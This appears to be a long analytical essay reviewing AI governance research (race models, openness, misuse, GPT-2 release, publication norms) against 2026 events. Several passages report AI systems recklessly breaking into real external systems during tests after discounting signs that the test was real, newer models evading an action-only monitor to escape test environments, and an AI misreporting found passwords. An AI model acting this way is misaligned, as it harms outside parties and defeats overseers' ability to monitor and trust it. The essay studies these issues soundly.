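The 80% figure is a personal estimate that would be hard to test. Almost any project gives somebody experience, so a research group could count nearly all its work as a success. Muehlhauser's example of Ash Carter supports only part of Dafoe's case, since Carter had a concrete proposal as well as expertise and access.

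### Garfinkel's doubts

One of the strongest challenges to the agenda's assumptions came from inside GovAI. Garfinkel had raised doubts about the reasons for working on AI risk in a 2018 EA Global talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff*. He developed them in a long interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, mainly challenging the case made in *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that the interview took place about a year before its release.

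That case often relied on what Garfinkel called a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI is unimpressive until one group suddenly builds a system far more capable than anything before it. If progress is smoother, people will see weaker systems fail first and have a chance to correct the faults.

He also questioned the step from the claim that intelligence and goals *can* vary independently to the claim that they probably *will*, because engineers do not pick goals at random. A house-cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust, for example, might throw away dusty valuables or rip open the couch to get at the dust inside. Nobody would consider it a competent cleaner, so its makers could not finish the product without teaching it more of what people want. On this view, progress in capability often depends on progress in alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend.

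Garfinkel also argued that even if AI transforms the world, people today may not be able to steer the result. It is hard to say what anyone could have done during the rise of farming or industry that would predictably have made the present better. He did not conclude that the risks were negligible, and he still supported work on them.

One reply, *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, announced 80 minutes of video in answer to a 158-minute interview and objected that an interview is harder to analyze than a written article. The better answer is that the classic arguments were overextended rather than wrong. They show that a very capable system could have dangerous goals, but showing that such a system is likely also requires evidence about how developers actually train AI, which later writers added.

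Events in 2026 give each side some support. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that they were not, and pursued their tasks recklessly. As Garfinkel expected, the failures appeared before anything irreversible happened, and the company could study them. But the models could already break into real systems before they were reliably aligned. Early warnings may also become harder to spot. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that, when told to escape weak simulated test environments, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

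### The agenda in late 2026

Dafoe wrote that AI experts saw roughly a 10% chance within a decade, and 25% within two, of AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power about as much as nuclear weapons or even the Industrial Revolution. According to his footnote, the figures came from a survey of AI researchers and were for a much more demanding threshold, AI better than all humans at all tasks. Since AI could transform the world well before it reached that level, Dafoe probably understated how likely the experts would have considered the transformative AI he described.

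Counting from publication, the two periods end in 2028 and 2038. AI has not met the stricter standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that none of six recent models reached the level it expects of its staff on any task taken from Epoch's own work. The looser standard is harder to judge. AI has changed mathematics very quickly, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen only 2.1% in a year, which does not suggest a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Even a clear result by 2028 would be weak evidence about whether 10% was the right number.

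Dafoe's questions have held up better than his description of the technology. In 2018 he could call AI systems narrow and say that they failed at simple common-sense questions. General-purpose models now do work that once needed specialized ones, such as the protein design that OpenAI described in November 2026. But progress has been uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. So far, the answer to Dafoe's first question seems to be that one kind of system can unlock many abilities without making them all equally strong.

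He also expected AI to reduce the share of national income that goes to workers. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The fall is consistent with Dafoe's expectation, though the figure alone does not show how much of it is due to AI.

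The agenda's most specific test is a scenario Dafoe called "urgent, though not implausible". In it, a leading lab realizes that with a big push it could probably develop, within 6 to 24 months, superhuman abilities in strategic domains such as cyber-operations, persuasion, science and perhaps AI research itself. Nobody yet knows which abilities will come first or how to make them safe, and the lab, governments and the public all need advice.

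Much of this resembles events in late 2026. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests. In a joint statement in December, the two companies said that, after informing the government, they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Dario Amodei, whom Dafoe had singled out for thanks in 2018, now runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

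The scenario differs from 2026 mainly in centering on a single lab. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish comparable results within days of each other, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. With rivals so close, a lab achieves little by waiting unless its rivals wait too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

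Superhuman AI research, the last item on Dafoe's list, is still only a forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, which is close to the upper end of Dafoe's range of 6 to 24 months. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

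## Early models of racing and openness

When Dafoe wrote in 2018 that competition makes AI developers careless, FHI already had a mathematical version of the claim. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes a simple game between teams in an AI race, a competition in which each developer has reason to give up safety for speed. Bostrom then drew on the same reasoning about races in a paper on whether AI developers should share their work.

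### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI if it ignored safety, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

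A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and taking more risk gains little, but if µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking more risk.

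Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. For example, two teams might have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, with µ = 1 and e = 1.

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s × e/µ = 1/2, so s = 0.5, and the stronger team wins with a 50% chance of disaster.

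If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. With n teams, a team with capability c chooses the safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where e measures the enmity between teams. For two teams with e = 1, this is c/2, so teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.25. The stronger team still wins, but its safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

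If every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, which is 0.3/1 = 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The weaker team could tie only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain. Halving the enmity lets the leader double its safety to 0.6. The weaker team then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from losing. To win, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth no more than losing.

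Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Less enmity (e) always makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, the importance of capability. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. With µ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% if teams know no one's capability, and from 67% to 83% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams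 is seldom weak.

Surprisingly, ignorance is safest. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on a common capability index.

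Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them and favoring technical approaches where skipping safety gives little advantage. The model's percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e. Some of its results are also too stark to take literally, such as the prediction that two fully hostile teams that know they are exactly tied would abandon safety altogether.

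### What happens when teams can respond

In the race model everyone chooses once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals, slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

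The risk of disaster may have to be very high before firms prefer to slow down together. Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 30% a year if they race flat out, and that safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. Slowing capabilities to the pace of safety would then halve profit growth to 15% a year. If the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms profit more from racing unless the chance of disaster is at least about 14% a year. This assumes that the firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to others would slow down at a lower risk.

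*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that a shared risk does not deter racing. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the disaster whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect its decision. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion because, in their model, a pause by the leader directly reduces the danger and is visible to the rival.

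Firms' ability to react to each other also changes the 2013 result about information. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model nobody can react, so knowledge only helps teams judge how much risk to take. Even in one-off races, the effect of information can go either way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that states compete less if they discover that they are far apart, and more if they discover that they are close. The 2013 finding is therefore a poor argument for secrecy between companies that can monitor each other.

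Other results have held up better. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed, which supports the original warning about extra teams. Enmity also matters in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which Dafoe co-wrote. A moderately hostile state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, but a very hostile one may gamble on it sooner.

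Developers can also have an incentive to cut corners when a disaster would not hit everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers work over many rounds, and those who ignore safety move faster but risk losing only their own gains. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe a result from this line of work that, without policy incentives, firms often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals.

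### The harm in talking about a race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, objected that talk of an AI race can itself do harm. People who believe they are in a race may cooperate less and cut more corners, even if the belief was false to begin with. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the FHI model well and had discussed it with its authors, who thanked him. Because of this concern, Bova and colleagues mostly wrote "competition" instead of "race".

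In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and constant talk of a race could push both toward the worse outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

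But avoiding the word "race" would not remove the competitive pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stated that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The objection applies better to people who use the race as a reason to hurry than to Armstrong and colleagues, who recommended trust and joint projects. Even so, a model that fixes the level of enmity leaves out the possibility that describing rivals as enemies could turn them into enemies.

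### Bostrom on openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* came out as an FHI report in 2016, soon after the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, had argued that the best defense against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it. In the 2017 journal version of the paper, Bostrom replied that this depends on what developers share and when.

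| What developers share | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, but may tighten the race near the end |
| Data | Much like code, with added privacy concerns; often useful only for one application |
| Safety techniques | Clearly good, unless sharing them reveals too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
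| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

In the short term, sharing code and science lets more people use existing methods, because copying costs almost nothing. The longer-term effect on research is less clear, because companies may invest less if they cannot keep the profits from their discoveries. Bostrom pointed out that they would still have reasons to invest, because they would have a head start over imitators, related products to sell, and an advantage in hiring researchers who want to publish. He concluded that a developer who chose to be more open about basic research would probably speed up progress and do some good, but he found the effect of requiring openness from everyone too hard to predict.

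He expected the near-term benefits of faster progress to outweigh harms such as new weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. The evidence for this was mostly that earlier automation had eventually made people much richer. That is a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence about harms to people who do not share in the gains.

Bostrom's main long-term worry was that openness would make it harder for a leading developer to pause for safety work. A developer might finish an AI system but need six more months to install and test ways to control it. If its rivals were less than six months behind, it might lose the lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. Sharing code and algorithms would bring rivals closer together and increase their number, and with enough rivals at least one would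 probably go ahead without safeguards.

Openness could also help a small group win. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea needed to build an AI, and a team of ten has a 65% chance. If the AI requires three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 275 times as likely to succeed, because (0.65/0.10)³ ≈ 275. If two of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. However, if computing power is what limits developers, sharing ideas favors whoever can afford the most computers.

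Bostrom weighed these dangers against the value of outside scrutiny. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, since they get less feedback on it. Openness would also make it harder for one group to keep all the benefits of AI. Krakovna (2016), responding to the debate in *Clopen AI*, noted that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating such power in a few hands. Bostrom's view also depends on moral priorities. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want AI soon.

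Nick Bostrom considered a compromise in which developers share their work early and stop when advanced AI is near. But if they can stop, their early openness doesn't guarantee that they will share the benefits later. OpenAI's history illustrates the problem, since the company now keeps the trained parameters of its strongest models private.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The dispute over openness today is mostly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bostrom did not discuss these separately. He expected developers who shared code to still differ in computing power and data, but releasing a trained model also shares much of what a developer gained from both.

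Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leader. A leader that paused for Bostrom's six months could therefore expect an open model to reach its old level in about half that time. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

This does not show that openness caused the close race. The leading American companies are also within a few months of one another, although they do not release the weights of their best models. Keeping all weights secret would therefore not give the leader a six-month lead. Downloading a model is much easier than building its successor, which takes computing power and skilled staff. Open weights probably increase the number of people who can use powerful AI more than the number who can win the race to improve it.

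That makes misuse the more immediate concern. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The delay gives defenders some time to find and repair weaknesses with better tools, but they may not repair them fast enough. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

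It is harder to say how much damage follows. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and there was little public sign of serious harm more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert largely kept to his view, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but he admitted he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word. A month without visible disaster is weak evidence, because nobody can recall the model if it causes harm later.

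*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position and proposes deciding how openly to release each model by assessing its risks and showing that it is safe. It found no commonly adopted standards for doing so. Bostrom's distinctions support this approach, since a company can publish its safety methods and test results without publishing the model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent delay to improve security and alignment is a practical test of race reasoning. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

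In the 2013 model, a leader gives up some of its lead for safety, so a company several months ahead could well wait six weeks. But Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch's index in October, and a tied company should give up nothing for safety if the rivalry is as hostile as the model allows. The delay is therefore evidence against the most extreme version of the theory, but only weak evidence, because better security also protects Anthropic's own property and the delay seems to have slowed the company only slightly.

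The AI Futures Project estimated the effect at two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued the rest of its research. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break and would use its computers for other kinds of training.

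Anthropic's other measure, which may achieve more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland estimated that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which by the same estimates would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explained that researchers would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

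Amodei also disputes the race model's assumption that safety only slows a company down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which careful companies attract better staff and rivals copy them to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. If this works, some precautions hold a company back less than they do in the model, or even help it overall. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and he accepts that there is real commercial pressure in the other direction. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

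Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume work only if the talks failed. Another of StanislavKrym's readers defended Amodei. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, and 60% if a rival does, then by its own estimate stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. A company can reason this way without hostility toward its rival if it is confident that it is more careful, and two companies with that confidence will both keep going. Bostrom had warned in a note to his openness paper that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

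## Publishing AI research that could be misused

Bostrom's paper on openness dealt mainly with competition between developers. But publishing AI research can also help criminals, terrorists and repressive governments. FHI's researchers first surveyed those threats, then asked when publication helps attackers more than the people trying to stop them.

### The Malicious Use report

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, a researcher at FHI's sister institute in Cambridge, chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 36 listed participants included specialists in computer security, drones, autonomous weapons and law, as well as AI researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical.

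*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the results a year later. Seven of its 26 authors gave FHI as an affiliation. Three worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei. Others came from universities, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security company Endgame and Open Philanthropy. The report considered only deliberate harm from technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It excluded accidents, unemployment and races between developers.

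They sorted the threats by target and wrote short fictional scenarios to illustrate them:

| Domain | What attackers threaten | One of the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Computer systems and data | Criminals use AI to find software flaws, infect hundreds of millions of devices and demand €300 from each victim |
| Physical | People and infrastructure | A cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb recognizes a finance minister and explodes |
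| Political | Free and truthful public debate | Police software flags a man as a threat after he posts angry rants and buys smoke bombs |

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change security threats in three ways. It would expand existing threats by doing work that used to require skilled people. It would create new ones, such as imitating a particular person's voice, or fooling a self-driving car by changing a few pixels in its view of a stop sign. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

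Their main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim. Attackers have usually had to choose between quality and quantity, but AI could let them have both. If a tailored message fools one person in ten and a generic one fools one in 10,000, a criminal who writes 20 tailored messages a day gets two victims, the same number as one who sends 20,000 generic messages. A criminal with software that tailors all 20,000 would get 2,000 victims.

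The report made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should consider possible misuse when choosing projects, and warn the people affected if they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of research that can help or harm, such as computer security. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

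These recommendations are hard to disagree with and commit no one to much. The ideas about openness were more specific, although Brundage and colleagues offered them only as subjects for research. Researchers might assess the risks of some papers before publishing them, or share certain results only with trusted organizations. Companies might offer "central access", which lets customers use a system without getting its technical details. The leading American companies now sell their best models this way. The report also warned companies not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Central access can both limit misuse and protect commercial secrets, so outsiders can seldom tell which purpose matters more.

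### How the forecasts have fared

In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cited a survey in which 62% of respondents at the Black Hat security conference expected AI to be used in attacks within a year.

The forecasts about digital attacks now look accurate. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though the AI sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat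 warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell security products and could profit from the warning, but the earlier cases give it some support.

The ransom scenario was too optimistic about timing. In it, large companies and governments have AI tools for finding flaws for a year or two before criminals adopt them, but Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models in October 2026 was a gap of only six to seven months. The scenario was more accurate about who would suffer. In it, fully updated computers mostly escape, and the victims are people with old phones and unpatched devices.

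Impersonation has also happened much as the report expected. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that someone using an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The report's physical scenarios mostly involved robots, drones and self-aiming rifles. None included a chatbot that answers an attacker's questions, but Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the attack.

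Some of the most alarming breaches of 2026 were accidental. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The 2018 report excluded accidents, so it offered little guidance on such cases, even though the victim has to repair the same damage as after a deliberate attack.

None of this shows how good the group's judgment was overall. Brundage and colleagues put no probabilities on their scenarios and said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can report only the misuse they detect in their own products.

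### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI soon had to make the kind of decision the report had discussed. Its language model GPT-2, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write several coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Brundage, Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the announcement's six authors, had also co-written the Malicious Use report. Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI in 2018.

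The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. The company later described this as a staged release, but it seems to have adopted that policy only after the first announcement. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position in May.

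Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping its model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that this was a reason for more openness, since researchers need the tools to guard against them. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) quoted the Malicious Use report with approval and argued for releasing the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that progress in AI is sustainable only if researchers consider how people might misuse their models.

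Another complaint was unequal access. OpenAI gave four research partners early access to the larger models, under legal agreements that took extensive negotiation. Researchers who had neither such an agreement nor a lot of computing power had to wait. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledged the problem and wrote that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with few resources. The report listed its authors by size of contribution, and Brundage was second.

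The partners' results gave some grounds for concern. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, the figure was around 75%, about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. That weakened the case for holding back the 1.5-billion version once the 774-million version was public.

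OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organized disinformation and abuse. Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse of GPT-2 there and only a few explicit plans for it. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed that interest to press coverage of its own announcement, so the warning seems to have briefly attracted some of the people it was meant to stop. The company acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

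OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model did little visible harm, but there is no good evidence that it prevented harm. GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals, and others could build it themselves. By August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two master's students at Brown University published their copy, partly to show how easy it was to make. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish another but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

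Later writers kept the idea of staged release but tried to fix its problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors could criticize a developer without fear of losing access. Staged release also depends on developers securing what they have not yet released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described how the trained parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first let people use it online.

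### Why software flaws are a special case

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure" from it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, and he criticized OpenAI for taking much longer. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that neither side should rely on the comparison. Their argument also casts doubt on a recommendation in the Malicious Use report, which Dafoe co-wrote, to adopt computer security practices where they applied.

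Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before publishing it. This tends to help defenders because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Another reason is that attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key for one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. The problem is worse with nuclear weapons, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

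Shevlane and Dafoe asked how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. What researchers release therefore matters as much as whether they publish. A new idea helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

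How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many people will work on a defense, whether a good defense exists, and how hard it is to put in place. The table below compares a flaw in a web browser with a method for copying someone's voice on the main factors.

| Factor | Browser flaw | Voice copying |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Quite possibly | Some governments might, but most fraudsters could not |
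| Can attackers use what is published? | Yes, if it includes working attack code | Experts can use a paper; almost anyone can use a finished tool |
| Would defenders know without publication? | Often not, as it is one flaw among many | They probably know that voices can be faked, but not how well |
| Is there a good fix? | Yes, a patch | Only partial ones |
| Can the fix spread easily? | Yes, through automatic updates | No, because people and companies must change their habits |

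When researchers find a security flaw in a browser, the sensible policy is to tell the maker, wait for a patch and then publish. Waiting does not solve the problem with voice copying. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed a real case in which criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, a useful ability that nobody wants to give up. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money, but each company has to adopt that rule itself, and families rarely will.

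Automatic detection would help less than it seems. Suppose 1% of a million calls use a copied voice, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the fake calls and 95% of the genuine ones. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine calls, so about five alarms in six would be false. Somebody would also have to monitor the calls. And if the detector is public, attackers can test their fakes on it and use only the ones that pass.

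The factors therefore favor publicly describing the danger of voice copying while withholding the tool, at least for a time. They are not decisive, because Shevlane and Dafoe considered only the security benefits of publication. Voice copying also lets people who are losing their speech keep a version of their own voice, which could justify releasing the tool even if it makes fraud somewhat easier.

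Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. One reason is that AI is especially good at imitating people, and social habits are harder to fix than code. The argument is a persuasive warning against treating AI research like software flaws, but it is less useful for particular decisions because the paper does not measure any of the factors or explain how to weigh them.

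Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to ignore that argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice makes sense for people trying to establish a norm, since everyone could otherwise use the same excuse. But a group that holds back alone, in a field without such a norm, may lose the benefits of publication and gain very little security. OpenAI was close to that position in 2019, and it had been unable to find out how much progress most other groups had made.

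AI that finds software flaws is hard to place on either side of the comparison, because defenders can patch each flaw, but a published tool may reveal flaws faster than they can. Garfinkel and Dafoe had already modeled how the balance between attack and defense shifts as both sides invest more.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Few researchers face a decision as prominent as OpenAI's, but in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to make all its authors think about the consequences of their work. It required every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering ethical questions and both good and bad effects on society. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had argued in 2018 that reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do, so the idea did not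 come from GovAI.

GovAI quickly tried to make the rule more useful. *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* (Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, including Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) advised researchers to discuss risks as well as benefits, admit uncertainty, and consider the consequences even of theoretical work. It also suggested concentrating on effects that were significant, neglected and tractable, the criteria effective altruists use to choose causes.

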